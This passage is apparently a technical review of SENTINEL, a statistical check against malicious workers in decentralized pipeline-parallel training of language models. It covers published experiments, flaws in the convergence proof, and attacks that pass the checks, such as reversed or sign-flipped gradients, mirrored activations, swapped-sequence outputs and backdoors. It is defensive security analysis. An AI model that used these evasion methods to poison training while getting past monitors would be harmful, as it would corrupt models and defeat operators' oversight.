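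During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure such as an invalid loss. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that it missed, because the error occurred in an operation that the checks didn't cover. Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't always mean that the hardware is faulty, since one came from a bug in the training software.

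AEGIS also issues warnings based on statistics alone, which show how much confirmation helps. It compares mismatches across replicas and warns if one is, for example, a million times larger than the 90th percentile. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from one GPU that remained suspicious but passed every offline test. Three came from different GPUs during the model's warm-up, when SENTINEL's precision is also low.

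A volunteer network can't adopt AEGIS unchanged, because the checks run on the same GPU that is being checked. A dishonest participant could alter the results of the checks as well as the activations, so the replay would have to run on another machine. A SWARM trainer, which handles both the worker's input and its output, could send the input to a different replica of the same stage and compare the two outputs.

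In the 40-layer example, the owner keeps one trusted worker at every stage, and that worker could do the replays. If the verifier flagged each of the seven volunteers on 0.44% of steps, repeating the flagged work would take about 3% of the trusted worker's time. A replay would also settle most questions of blame. If an honest worker at stage 7 received a false activation, its output would match the trusted worker's output on the same input, so the verifier could clear that worker and look at earlier stages. When more than half of the workers at a stage look wrong, a few replays could show whether training or an attack was responsible.

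AEGIS requires identical results, but this comparison would need some tolerance for differences in rounding and weights between honest replicas. A replay also happens only after a statistical test raises suspicion, so it doesn't catch false signals whose scores stay inside the fence.

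## What have these checks caught in experiments?

Nearly all the published evidence on how well statistical checks between pipeline stages work comes from the SENTINEL paper. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained dozens of models under attack. They recorded which workers SENTINEL banned and how well each model predicted text after training. In the main experiment, SENTINEL stopped almost every attack on activations. On the same dataset, it caught none of the attackers who changed only the signs of their gradients, and these attackers did more damage than the paper's wording suggests.

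### The main experiment

The model is the 600-million-parameter Llama-3 from earlier sections, split into 16 stages of one layer each, with eight workers per stage. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage are malicious, and all workers in the first stage and the last two stages are honest. The detection percentages are consistent with 24 attackers in total among the 128 workers. All workers behave honestly for a 1,000-step warm-up, then the attackers start in groups of six, and training ends at step 5,000. The workers are simulated on a few servers with eight GPUs each.

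All attackers in a run use the same attack, either on activations or on activation gradients:

- *Constant*: replace every number with 0, or every number with 1.
- *Random value*: replace the signal with random numbers.
- *Reversal*: multiply the signal by −1.
- *Random sign*: flip the signs of 1%, 10% or 30% of the numbers.
- *Delay*: send the signal from 100 steps earlier.
- *Bias addition*: add an offset to the signal.
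- *Invisible noise*: add noise meant to pass for ordinary variation, at levels labelled 90%, 95% and 99%.

The table shows some results on C4, a dataset of web text. Without an attack, the validation loss was 3.82 whether or not the checks were on.

| Attack | F1 | Average steps to a ban | Loss with checks | Loss without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On activations** | | | | |
| Zeros | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
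| Random value | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Reversal | 100% | 6.4 | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Random sign, 1% | 100% | 6.3 | 3.83 | 4.67 |
| Delay | 94.1% | 13.2 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Bias addition | 88.0% | 14.6 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Invisible noise, 99% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| **On gradients** | | | | |
| Zeros | 100% | 6.4 | 3.83 | 3.94 |
| Random value | 100% | 1.0 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Reversal | 0% | none banned | 3.89 | 3.89 |
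| Random sign, 1% | 0% | none banned | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Random sign, 30% | 0% | none banned | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| Delay | 100% | 7.3 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Bias addition | 100% | 1.0 | 3.83 | 10.81 |
| Invisible noise, 99% | 88.4% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

SENTINEL banned every attacker in 11 of the 12 activation runs on C4, usually after six or seven steps. A ban normally takes five violations, so nearly every false signal must have counted as a violation. The loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 in all 12 runs.

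Without checks, workers that sent zeros left the model with a loss of 11.76, which is no better than uniform guessing. The losses near 7.7, also from runs without checks, are probably close to what a model would reach if it learned only how common each token is.

SENTINEL sometimes banned honest workers. The percentages for the activation delay attack are consistent with three wrongful bans. On FineWeb, another web dataset, precision against 10% random sign flips was only 51.1%, which is consistent with banning 24 attackers and 23 honest workers. SENTINEL banned no honest workers during the same attack on C4 and a third dataset, OpenWebText, so the precision from a single run is only a rough guide.

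### The gradient attacks that SENTINEL missed

SENTINEL caught no attackers in the four C4 runs with reversed or randomly flipped gradient signs, and the results on FineWeb were the same. On OpenWebText, it banned mostly honest workers. The percentages are consistent with bans on 4 attackers and 29 honest workers with 1% random flips, and on 1 attacker and 18 honest workers with 10% flips. The loss in both runs was slightly higher than without any checks.

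As explained earlier, SENTINEL's reference for gradients is too close to zero to reveal a wrong sign.

An undetected attack that increases the loss from 3.82 to 3.99 raises perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, from about 46 to 54, or by 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks on the loss as negligible, which is fair if the comparison is with a loss of 11.76. Reversing gradients has a milder effect, raising perplexity by about 8%. When the gradients from two of eight replicas are reversed, the average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by about half. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, makes up for some of this reduction by adjusting its steps to the typical size of the gradients.

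A difference of 0.17 is too large to be due to chance. When Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two of the activation attacks with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.008. The losses of two FineWeb runs without attackers, one with checks and one without, differed by 0.022, which also indicates how much the loss varies between runs.

An attacker who flips 1% of gradient signs would raise the loss by about as much as cutting the training length in half. In the paper's runs without attackers, the C4 loss was 3.82 after 5,000 steps and 3.35 after 30,000. That is a drop of about 0.18 per doubling of the training length, if each doubling between those points lowers the loss by the same amount.

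Without checks, workers that send zero gradients raise the loss to 3.94. Dolatabadi and colleagues count this as an attack, and SENTINEL stops it within seven steps. The random sign attacks do at least as much damage but continue until the end of the run.

SENTINEL also failed against invisible noise on gradients, though less obviously. On C4, it eventually banned 75% to 79% of the attackers using this method, with F1 scores of 86% to 88%. But the bans took 102 to 230 steps on average, and the remaining attackers kept attacking. The final loss was 3.94 to 3.97, about as bad as in the random sign runs where SENTINEL caught nobody. The checks still helped, since the loss without them was about 4.2.

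Two of the gradient results are hard to explain from the attack names alone. Flipping 1% of the signs at random did more harm on all three datasets than reversing the whole gradient, although it should leave the gradient almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the correct one unless a few entries dominate. Flipping 30% of the signs did no more harm than flipping 1%, which suggests that a few very large entries are not the cause.

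The delay attack is also puzzling. A gradient from 100 steps earlier should look much like an honest gradient for a different text, so a comparison with a moving average can't easily reject it. Yet SENTINEL caught every attacker who used this delay, and it also did well with much shorter delays. Without checks, the loss rose to 10.16, far above the 3.94 for the attack that sends zeros, so the delayed gradients were probably abnormal in some other way, such as their size. A free-rider who sends old gradients of ordinary size may be harder to detect than these attackers were.

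### Mixtures of attacks

In a second set of experiments, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage are malicious, and all start attacking at the same time. Each uses a randomly chosen attack on either activations or gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested other models and longer runs, using similar mixes of attacks with fewer attackers active at once. Two of those models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks.

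| Model and data | Loss without attack | Loss with attack and checks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 0.6B, C4 | 3.821 | 3.831 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3 0.6B, FineWeb | 3.840 | 3.827 | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3 0.6B, OpenWebText | 3.778 | 3.784 | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama-4 0.4B (experts) | 3.628 | 3.617 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 1B (experts) | 3.393 | 3.421 | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
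| Llama-3 4B | 3.668 | 3.714 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3 0.6B, C4, 30,000 steps | 3.347 | 3.357 | 76.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| NanoGPT 0.25B, C4, 30,000 steps | 3.650 | 3.747 | 91.2% | 86.1% | 88.6% |

In the first three runs, the final loss is within about 0.01 of the clean run, even though SENTINEL missed three to five of the 39 attackers. This is better protection than the main experiment suggests, probably because few attackers were randomly assigned a gradient attack that SENTINEL can't detect, so their false gradients had little weight in the average over replicas. A real attacker who had read the paper could instead have every malicious worker flip gradient signs. The rows of zeros in the main experiment are therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than the averages here.

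The results for the two mixture-of-experts models are encouraging because Dolatabadi and colleagues reused the settings from the 0.6-billion-parameter model without retuning them. The percentages for the Llama-4 model are consistent with 13 honest workers being banned along with 36 attackers, so the settings may have been too strict for that model.

The run with the 4-billion-parameter model used 176 workers in 22 stages. SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers, and the loss was 0.046 higher than in the clean run, which means about 5% higher perplexity. Like the mixture-of-experts runs, this one included only activation attacks, so it provides no evidence about gradient attacks at that size.

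The longest runs lasted 30,000 steps. Half the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, which violates SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority, but only one attacked at a time. The median time from the start of an attack to a ban was five steps on every dataset. The average was much longer, up to 320 steps in one NanoGPT run, so a minority of attackers kept going for hundreds or thousands of steps.

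Dolatabadi and colleagues write that the loss closely follows the clean run in these longer experiments. This is true for Llama-3, where the gap was at most 0.01 on all three datasets, but not for NanoGPT, a small model with the older GPT-2 design. On C4, NanoGPT ended 0.097 above its clean run, which is about 10% higher in perplexity. That gap is larger than the gap in any of the 5,000-step mixtures, even though the F1 score was fairly high at 88.6%.

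### A larger grid and a larger model

Two further set-ups used one attack at a time, with 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage malicious. The first kept the same model but doubled the number of replicas to 16 per stage, for a total of 256 workers. SENTINEL's recall was at least 93.6% in seven of the eight runs. In the eighth, where attackers added an offset to their activations, recall was 25.6%, which is consistent with catching 20 of 78 attackers. The loss was 3.98 in that run and between 3.89 and 3.95 in the others.

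The second set-up trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 workers. SENTINEL again caught every attacker who sent random values, old signals or noise, though it made many false accusations in the run where attackers sent old activations. It caught none of those who added an offset to activations or gradients. The activation offset did little harm, but the gradient offset raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.81, which is an increase in perplexity of about 9%.

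The gradient offset attack shows most clearly how results vary between set-ups. On the smaller model, SENTINEL banned the attackers after a single step, and without checks they drove the loss to 10.81. On the larger model, they went undetected for the whole run but did far less damage. The offset was probably much smaller relative to honest gradients in that run, so two attacks with the same name may not be equally strong. Recall on one model is therefore a poor predictor of recall on another unless the strength of the attack is also known.

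### What happens when attackers coordinate?

In the main experiment, only a quarter of the attackers started together. Dolatabadi and colleagues varied this share in a separate test, in which three of the eight workers at a stage were attackers that added invisible noise to activations. Detection worked well until about 60% of the attackers acted at once. Beyond that, SENTINEL wrongly flagged many more honest workers.

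Sixty percent of three attackers is 1.8 workers out of eight, or 22.5% of a stage. Precision starts to fall when fewer than a quarter of the workers at a stage attack together, although the honest-majority assumption allows almost half. An operator who relies only on that assumption could overestimate how much coordination the checks tolerate.

In the first three mixed runs, all the attackers started together and precision was still 82% to 92%, which seems to contradict this. The reason may be that these attackers used different attacks. Their distortions may partly cancel each other out in the reference, whereas three attackers using the same attack can push it in one direction.

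Without the moving average, SENTINEL banned many honest workers, as noted earlier, and also failed to protect the model. The final loss was 6.25, compared with 3.83 with the moving average. The percentages imply that 104 workers were banned, which is the total number at the 13 stages not assumed to be honest, so the checks may have removed every worker they could.

### Compressed signals and robust averaging

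Real volunteer networks compress the activations and gradients they send, so Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated some of the attacks with 25-fold compression. The attackers altered the compressed numbers directly. SENTINEL caught all of the attackers in 10 of the 12 runs with a single type of attack. In the other two, it caught 75% of those adding constant offsets to activations and none of those adding random offsets. The loss with undetected random offsets was 4.32, compared with 4.25 in the best runs, which makes perplexity about 8% higher.

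These single-attack runs did not include reversal, random sign flips or invisible noise, the attacks SENTINEL handled worst on uncompressed gradients. The good results here therefore don't show that compression makes those attacks easier to detect. A run with mixed attacks reached an F1 of 92.8%.

The researchers also combined SENTINEL with robust averaging of the parameter gradients, using two well-known rules, Krum and Bulyan. Krum uses the one gradient closest to its neighbours, while Bulyan selects several gradients and then averages the values nearest the median for each weight. These experiments used the FineWeb dataset and a mixture of attacks.

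| Averaging method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 |
| Krum | 93.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 3.873 |
| Bulyan | 85.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 3.883 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of defence are compatible and that robust averaging has no significant effect on training. The runs remained stable, but the loss was about 0.05 higher, possibly because Krum discards the gradients from seven of the eight replicas at each update, including honest ones.

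The mixture contains too few of the gradient attacks that SENTINEL misses to show whether a robust average can leave out the parameter gradients they corrupt. In principle it could, so an experiment using only those attacks would be more useful.

### The run on 128 cloud machines

The most realistic test was the SWARM run on 128 machines rented from Amazon, which used compressed signals and had 32 trainers acting as verifiers. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues stopped the run after 2,500 steps to limit the cost.

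With attacks on gradients only, SENTINEL had a recall of 75.0% and an F1 of 85.7%. With attacks on both activations and gradients, recall fell to 66.7% and F1 to 80.0%. SENTINEL removed no honest workers in either run. The loss curves show that training stayed steady with the checks but was seriously disrupted without them.

The researchers attribute the low recall to weak attacks that don't disrupt training, but this is only partly convincing. The gradient attacks in the first run were zeros, ones, random values, offsets and scaling. If "scaling" means reversal here, as it does in the main experiment, and attackers chose evenly among the five attacks, then a fifth of them used an attack that SENTINEL never caught in the simulated grid. That would account for most of the missed attackers. Reversal doesn't make training diverge, but it raised perplexity by 8% in the main experiment.

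The second run, which also included delays and random sign flips, is harder to explain this way. If attackers chose evenly among all the options for both kinds of signal, only about one in seven would have reversed or flipped gradient signs, yet SENTINEL missed one in three. The version with separate trainers probably also misses some attacks that a verifier that could see the whole grid would catch. Attackers who started late in the short run may also have had too little time to accumulate the violations needed for a ban.

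### How far can these results be trusted?

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL, and they also chose the attacks and tuned the thresholds for each main set-up. They acknowledge that it may not work against every attack strategy. No other group seems to have published a replication.

Most results come from a single run. Because of the expense, the researchers repeated only two attacks with different seeds, the delay and the 99% noise on activations. SENTINEL caught every attacker in all of those runs, and the average F1 was at least 99.6%. Both attacks are easy to detect, though, so the repetitions don't show how much its results vary for harder ones, such as offsets on activations, where recall ranged from 0% to 92% across the uncompressed set-ups.

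The runs were also short for their model sizes. In the main experiment, the model processed about 490 million tokens, or 0.9 per parameter. The 4-billion-parameter model processed the same number, or 0.12 per parameter. Pluralis-8B, the company's public run from May 2026, processed about 62 tokens per parameter. In a longer run, honest activations and gradients have more time to change, and attackers have more time to accumulate small effects. The 30,000-step experiments partly test this, at about 5 tokens per parameter for Llama-3.

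Few public projects would expect a quarter of their workers to be malicious, so the experiments are a strict test in that respect. But the high share of attackers also makes precision look better than it would in an ordinary run. The runs without attacks, in which SENTINEL banned nobody, better indicate how it would treat honest participants, although simulated workers are more alike than volunteers are.

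### Did Pluralis use such checks in its public runs?

Pluralis, the company behind SENTINEL, has the most obvious opportunity to test it on real volunteers. Its first public run, Node0-7.5B, checked only the integrity of participants' code, not the statistics of their activations or gradients. Snewin reports that the run had 303 active participants and that its loss fell to 2.75, close to that of a comparable centralized run. This suggests nobody seriously disrupted the run, but it doesn't show whether anyone tried.

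For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues, who include Dolatabadi, describe several other safeguards:

- Volunteers can hold only middle stages. Pluralis runs the first and last stages itself, much as the SENTINEL experiments assume.
- Each admitted machine receives a signed credential that soon expires. Pluralis can remove a participant by refusing to renew it.
- When replicas average their weights, only machines owned by Pluralis do the averaging. Volunteers' weights still count towards the result.
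- A worker's software shuts itself down if the gradients contain invalid values.
- The monitoring system alerts the operators if the loss diverges or gradients become extremely large.

None of these compares a worker's activations with a reference. The last two are designed to catch malfunctions and would miss a false signal of ordinary size. Many of the measurements also come from the worker's own software, so a participant who got an altered version past the admission check could falsify them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot directly confirm that an admitted machine is doing its work.

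Pluralis's volunteers also posed less risk than the word "permissionless" suggests. In an undated snapshot of its public dashboard during the 8B run, the company supplied 92% of the computing power and contributors supplied 8%. With shares like these, an honest majority at each stage is much easier to maintain than in the SENTINEL experiments, where it depends on strangers.

The operator of a public run can't measure recall, because nobody knows which participants are malicious. The operator could measure how often the checks would flag volunteers who are probably honest by recording alarms without acting on them. Pluralis-8B would have been a demanding test. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Replicas of a stage averaged only 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight went 400 steps between averages. In the main SENTINEL experiments, by contrast, replicas always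 have the same weights, so differences between their activations come almost entirely from the text.

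## How much of the attack space do the checks rule out in principle?

Unlike experiments, a proof could cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Dolatabadi and colleagues offer one for SENTINEL. They argue that a worker that stays under the threshold can change its signals only slightly, so training still ends up close to a good solution. The proof has a gap at its most important step. The gap can be repaired for one of the four tests, but the resulting limit on changes would still let a worker reverse everything in its activations that distinguishes one text from another.

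### From threshold to convergence

Suppose a share γ of the workers at a stage are malicious, and each adds a perturbation with a norm of at most ε to its honest activation. Dolatabadi and colleagues first bound the effect on the reference. The average over the replicas shifts by at most γε, and so does the moving average of these averages. For example, if two of eight workers each shift their activations by 4, the reference moves by at most 1.

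They then assume that the test is Lipschitz continuous. This means that there is a constant λ such that changing the signal or the reference by some distance changes the score by at most λ times that distance. The perturbation can therefore change the score by λε directly and by λγε through the reference. If the verifier lets the score rise by a margin τ above its honest value, the worker escapes detection when

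ε ≤ τ / (λ(1 + γ))

Dolatabadi and colleagues treat the right-hand side as the largest perturbation that can escape detection.

The error may grow as it passes through later stages. Let aⱼ be the largest factor by which stage j can stretch a small change to its input, and let cₛ limit how strongly the output of stage s responds to its own weights. With p stages in total, the amplification factor for an error at stage s is

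Gₛ = cₛ × aₛ₊₁ × aₛ₊₂ × … × aₚ

Averaging over replicas dilutes the error, so the parameter gradient at stage s is off by at most

ζ = γGₛτ / (λ(1 + γ))

Finally, they put this error into a standard analysis of gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. They assume that the loss is smooth and cannot fall below some minimum. Over T steps, the average squared norm of the gradient is then at most

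A/T + Bζ² + Cσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise from random batches, and A, B and C depend on the learning rate, the momentum, the smoothness of the loss and its starting value. The A/T term vanishes in a long run but the other two remain, so training reaches only the neighbourhood of a stationary point, a set of weights at which the gradient is zero. Halving τ would halve ζ and cut the attackers' term to a quarter of its size. Without attackers or momentum, the formula reduces to a well-known result for ordinary gradient descent.

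This guarantee is about the size of the gradient. In the main text, Dolatabadi and colleagues describe it as a limit on how far the final solution can be from the optimal one, which is a stronger claim because a model can have a small gradient and still be far from the best weights.

### A bound in the wrong direction

The theorem requires that every perturbation that passes the test is small, but the Lipschitz assumption implies only the converse, that small perturbations pass. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation can change a score, but it doesn't guarantee that a large perturbation changes the score at all.

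A test that gives every signal a score of zero satisfies the assumption for any positive λ. Putting λ = 1,000,000 into the formula would make the largest undetected perturbation look tiny, even though this test never flags anyone.

The theorem also seems wrong because its derivation never uses the assumption of an honest majority at each stage. If every worker at a stage were malicious, the formula would still limit each of them to τ/(2λ), even though they could gradually move the reference wherever they liked. The formula's limit on each attacker also gets tighter as the number of attackers grows.

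The main experiment contains a counterexample. SENTINEL caught none of the workers that reversed their gradients, even though reversing a gradient changes it by twice its own length, which is a large perturbation. Dolatabadi and colleagues point to a plot of more than 75 attack set-ups in which SENTINEL usually caught the most damaging attacks. The plot is good evidence about those attacks, but it can't replace the missing step for other attacks.

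The mean absolute difference allows a repair. Let b be the honest signal's score and T the threshold, and suppose that a false signal passes. The honest signal lies at an average distance of b from the reference, and the false one at no more than T. By the triangle inequality, the average change per entry is then at most

b + T

If attackers also corrupt the reference, the limit becomes (b + T)/(1 − γ). It now rises with the number of attackers, and there is no limit when all workers are malicious, as expected.

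The repaired bound excludes arbitrarily large false signals, but it does not shrink to zero as the operator tightens the threshold. If T falls below b, the verifier starts to flag typical honest workers, so attackers always have room for an average change of about 2b. Most of b comes from differences between texts, which calibration cannot remove. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for stages with large amplification factors, but these would reduce only the part of T that exceeds b.

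The other three tests can't be repaired in the same way. The sliced Wasserstein distance ignores the order of the token vectors, so the distance can be small even when the change is large. The sign flip ratio isn't Lipschitz continuous, because a tiny change, such as from 0.001 to −0.001, can flip an entry's sign. The z-scored distance has no finite λ either, because z-scoring a nearly constant signal greatly magnifies tiny changes.

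### How much room do 1,024 numbers leave?

Suppose the 1,024 coordinates of one token's activation vary independently around the reference, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest vector then lies at a Euclidean distance of √1,024 = 32 from the reference, and its mean absolute difference is about 0.80. SENTINEL's minimum distance of 15% for activations in the 128-worker run puts the threshold at about 0.92.

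| Change to the honest signal | Norm of the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| Largest undetected change under the published formula | 3.1 | at most 0.92 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.57 | 18 | 0.92 |
| Mirroring through the reference | 64 | 0.80 |
| Moving one coordinate away from the reference by 122 | 122 | 0.92 |

If a quarter of the workers are malicious, the published formula gives a noise size of 3.1, but noise of size 18, almost six times as large, also passes. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the honest deviation of 32 and the noise combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The total is √(32² + 18²), or about 37, which is only 15% more than the honest deviation alone.

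Tightening the margin from 15% to 0.1% makes it 150 times smaller but reduces the permitted noise only about 13-fold. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.045 would still pass.

The experiments are roughly consistent with this. In the bias addition attack, a worker adds independent random noise to its signal. SENTINEL caught 79% to 92% of workers that did this to activations in the main experiment, where the minimum distance was 15%. It caught 26% in the larger grid, where the minimum distance was 25%, which by the same calculation would let through noise of 0.75 standard deviations. It caught none in the larger model, where the minimum distance was 20%, which would let through 0.66 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because the noise may not have been equally strong in all these runs.

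Mirroring nearly reaches the repaired bound. It changes each coordinate by 1.60 on average, and the bound, b + T, is 1.72, so a proof that uses this test alone could not tighten the bound much. A worker can estimate the reference by averaging its own past outputs. For gradients it hardly needs to, because the reference is close to zero and mirroring is almost the same as reversing the sign, the attack that SENTINEL missed every time.

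The large change to one coordinate illustrates a problem that researchers first studied in data-parallel training. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) explain in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, which introduced Bulyan, that a distance between two gradients can't distinguish small disagreements on every coordinate from a large disagreement on one. For a distance based on p-th powers, the room to change a single coordinate grows as the p-th root of the number of coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates, this is a factor of 32 for Euclidean distance and 1,024 for a sum of absolute differences. They argue that convergence is not enough, because an attacker can use this room to make training converge to a poor model. In SENTINEL, the z-scored distance would probably catch a change of 122 to an ordinary coordinate, since an outlier that large would dominate the correlation.

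Whether a better test could close the gap depends partly on how small a shift any test can detect. Li and Neykov (2026) study this limit for an idealized version of the problem in *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations*. A tester receives vectors with independent normal noise on every coordinate and has to decide whether their average is zero or has shifted. If the shift is too small, no test can reliably detect it, even when nobody has tampered with the samples. For a single vector with d coordinates and a shift in an unknown direction, the smallest detectable shift is roughly d^(1/4) times the standard deviation of the noise, or 5.7 standard deviations for 1,024 coordinates, ignoring a constant factor.

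For a full SENTINEL activation with 12.6 million numbers, the limit would be about 60, while a 15% margin permits changes of about 2,000. In this model, a sharper test could therefore catch much smaller shifts. Real coordinates rise and fall together, so honest scores vary more than the model predicts and the achievable limit is higher.

The limit also assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the noise, but a dishonest worker can compute its honest output before deciding how to change it. If honest signals are distributed symmetrically around the reference, the worker can mirror each signal around the reference without changing the distribution. A test that only compares outputs with past outputs can't detect this, however large the change.

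### How much can later stages amplify an error?

Even a correct limit on the perturbation would be of little use if later stages could amplify it enormously. Suppose a transformer block adds an update to its input, and the update never changes by more than the input does. The block's output can still change by up to twice as much as its input. With two blocks per stage and 13 later stages, the worst-case amplification factor is 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

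Ordinary transformers don't satisfy this assumption. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so no finite aⱼ covers every input. They modified the architecture and limited the size of the weights to obtain a bound for the whole model. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the unconstrained model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

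Newhouse and colleagues note that this bound may be very loose. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation entry over 393,000 tokens was only 160. Ordinary errors probably grow far less than in the worst case, and an operator could measure their growth during training. But an attacker looks for the directions that later stages amplify most, so a security guarantee based on average growth would be too optimistic.

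The formula for Gₛ also underestimates the effect in some simple cases. Suppose a later stage multiplies its input h by 3, and the loss is half the square of the result. The gradient with respect to h is then 9h. Raising h by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.9, but multiplying the change by the stage's factor of 3 gives only 0.3. The two differ because the gradient depends on the value of h at which the later stages evaluate it. Dolatabadi and colleagues explicitly assume there is no such dependence, which is false even in this example.

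The bound on ζ covers the parameter gradient only at the attacker's own stage. Later stages compute their gradients from the false activation, and earlier stages receive activation gradients that depend on it. A complete bound would have to add up the errors at all stages, including errors caused by attackers at other stages.

The proof also restricts the momentum. It requires one of its constants to be positive and another to be negative. Working through the published formulas shows that both conditions can hold only if the momentum is below 1/√5 (about 0.45), whatever the learning rate. A common choice in practice is 0.9. A different proof could probably remove this restriction. The experiments used AdamW, which also rescales each weight's update and isn't covered by the theorem.

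### The right output for the wrong text

Mirroring depends on symmetry, which real activations have only approximately. In a simpler attack that doesn't require symmetry, the worker runs its layers correctly but sends the output for a different text from the same dataset.

Taken alone, this output is honest. It comes from the current weights and from text that could equally well have been in the batch. The only thing wrong is its link to the input. If a test looks only at the output and at a record of past outputs, then

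P(flag | honest output for another text) = P(flag | honest output)

The test can catch this attack no more often than it wrongly flags honest workers. Better distance measures, more data, and a neural network trained to recognize false signals don't help.

These tests check the marginal distribution of a stage's outputs, which describes how they vary over all texts in the dataset. Whether an output is correct depends on the conditional distribution, which describes the possible outputs for one particular input. Each input has essentially one correct output, because the stage's computation is deterministic apart from rounding.

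A worker doesn't need extra data for this, because it could shift the outputs within its own batch of 12 sequences, sending sequence 1's output in place of sequence 2's, and so on, with sequence 12's in place of sequence 1's. Each output keeps its original token positions, so even a separate reference for every position wouldn't detect the change. If the sequences are independent random samples, the rearranged activation has exactly the same distribution as an honest one. The last stage would then compare predictions based on one text with the next tokens of another.

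The damage depends on how many chains of workers this affects. If two of eight workers at each of 12 stages are malicious, only about 3% of chains contain no attacker. Almost every batch would then reach the last stage with the wrong text, and the later stages could learn little beyond how common each token is. The unprotected run with delayed activations ended at about the loss expected in that case.

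The same trick works on the backward pass. A worker can swap the activation gradients of different sequences, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The previous stage then combines each sequence's activations with another sequence's gradient, so most of the useful part of its parameter gradient should average out. The effect would probably be similar to sending zeros, but with extra noise.

A verifier can rule out more attacks if it also reads the stage's input. A transformer stage outputs its input plus an update, so for the same sequence, the input and output should resemble each other once the verifier subtracts the references. Swapped sequences would therefore stand out. SENTINEL doesn't make this comparison, although a SWARM trainer handles both the input and the output. An attacker could respond by keeping the correct input and adding the update for another text. More detailed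 comparisons would leave the attacker fewer options, but the verifier would need to recompute the stage to exclude every wrong output.

### Why did SENTINEL catch old signals?

One result from the main experiment seems to contradict this limit. SENTINEL caught every worker that sent delayed signals, even though those signals were honest outputs for other texts.

These signals most likely came from old weights. The activation reference in these runs mostly reflects the last few dozen steps, so an activation from 100 steps ago may no longer match it. The z-scored distance can be very sensitive to this mismatch. If honest activations have a correlation of 0.95 with the reference, their distance is 0.10, and a 15% margin puts the threshold at 0.115. A correlation just under 0.9425 would then trigger a flag.

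How long workers lasted before being banned supports this explanation. Workers that sent old activations lasted 10.7 to 14.8 steps on average across the three datasets, compared with about 6.4 for workers that sent zeros, so some of the old activations probably passed the checks. In the run with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the attackers lasted 67 steps. The reference in that run had a much longer memory and was about 100 steps old on average. But the checks still caught every attacker on the smaller model when Dolatabadi and colleagues gave its reference a similarly long memory, so reference age can't be the only factor.

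Drift can't easily explain why SENTINEL also caught gradients with very short delays. Another possibility is that the reference still contained the repeated gradient. If one of eight workers re-sends its gradient after one step, that gradient makes up 2.5% of the reference. Because the rest of the reference is mostly noise that has averaged out, even this small share would raise the correlation between the gradient and the reference from 0 to about 0.21, and lower the z-scored distance from 2 to 1.58. SENTINEL also flags unusually low distances, and this one is 21% below normal, well beyond the minimum deviation of 5%.

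The effect fades quickly, and the fall would be less than 5% for a delay of eight steps or more. It also requires the worker to repeat a signal that it sent, not one that it computed and held back. Neither explanation accounts for the very high loss in the unprotected run with delayed gradients.

None of these explanations applies to swapped sequences from the current batch, which come from the current weights and aren't yet in the reference. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test this attack. Doing so would take little work, since it only requires changing the order in which a simulated worker sends its sequences.

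### Which attacks remain?

The table below divides attacks into three classes. An attack is excluded if the verifier is certain to flag it, given an uncorrupted reference. It is bounded if it can pass only below a certain strength. It is untouched if a full-strength version can pass. The numbers assume independent coordinates and a 15% margin.

Under the theorem, backdoors fall in the last class, because a small gradient on ordinary text doesn't rule out hidden behaviour that a trigger activates.

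| Attack | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signals many times larger than honest ones | Excluded | The mean absolute difference exceeds the threshold |
| Zeros in place of gradients | Excluded | The mean absolute difference is far below its normal range |
| Independent noise on every coordinate | Bounded | Noise of up to 0.57 standard deviations passes |
| A large change to one coordinate | Bounded | The mean absolute difference allows a change of 122 standard deviations, but other tests may allow less |
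| Old signals | Bounded | They pass only if the weights have changed little |
| A small push in the same direction at every step | Bounded at each step | The bound doesn't limit the total effect on the weights |
| Mirrored activations and reversed gradients | Untouched | The distance from the reference stays about the same |
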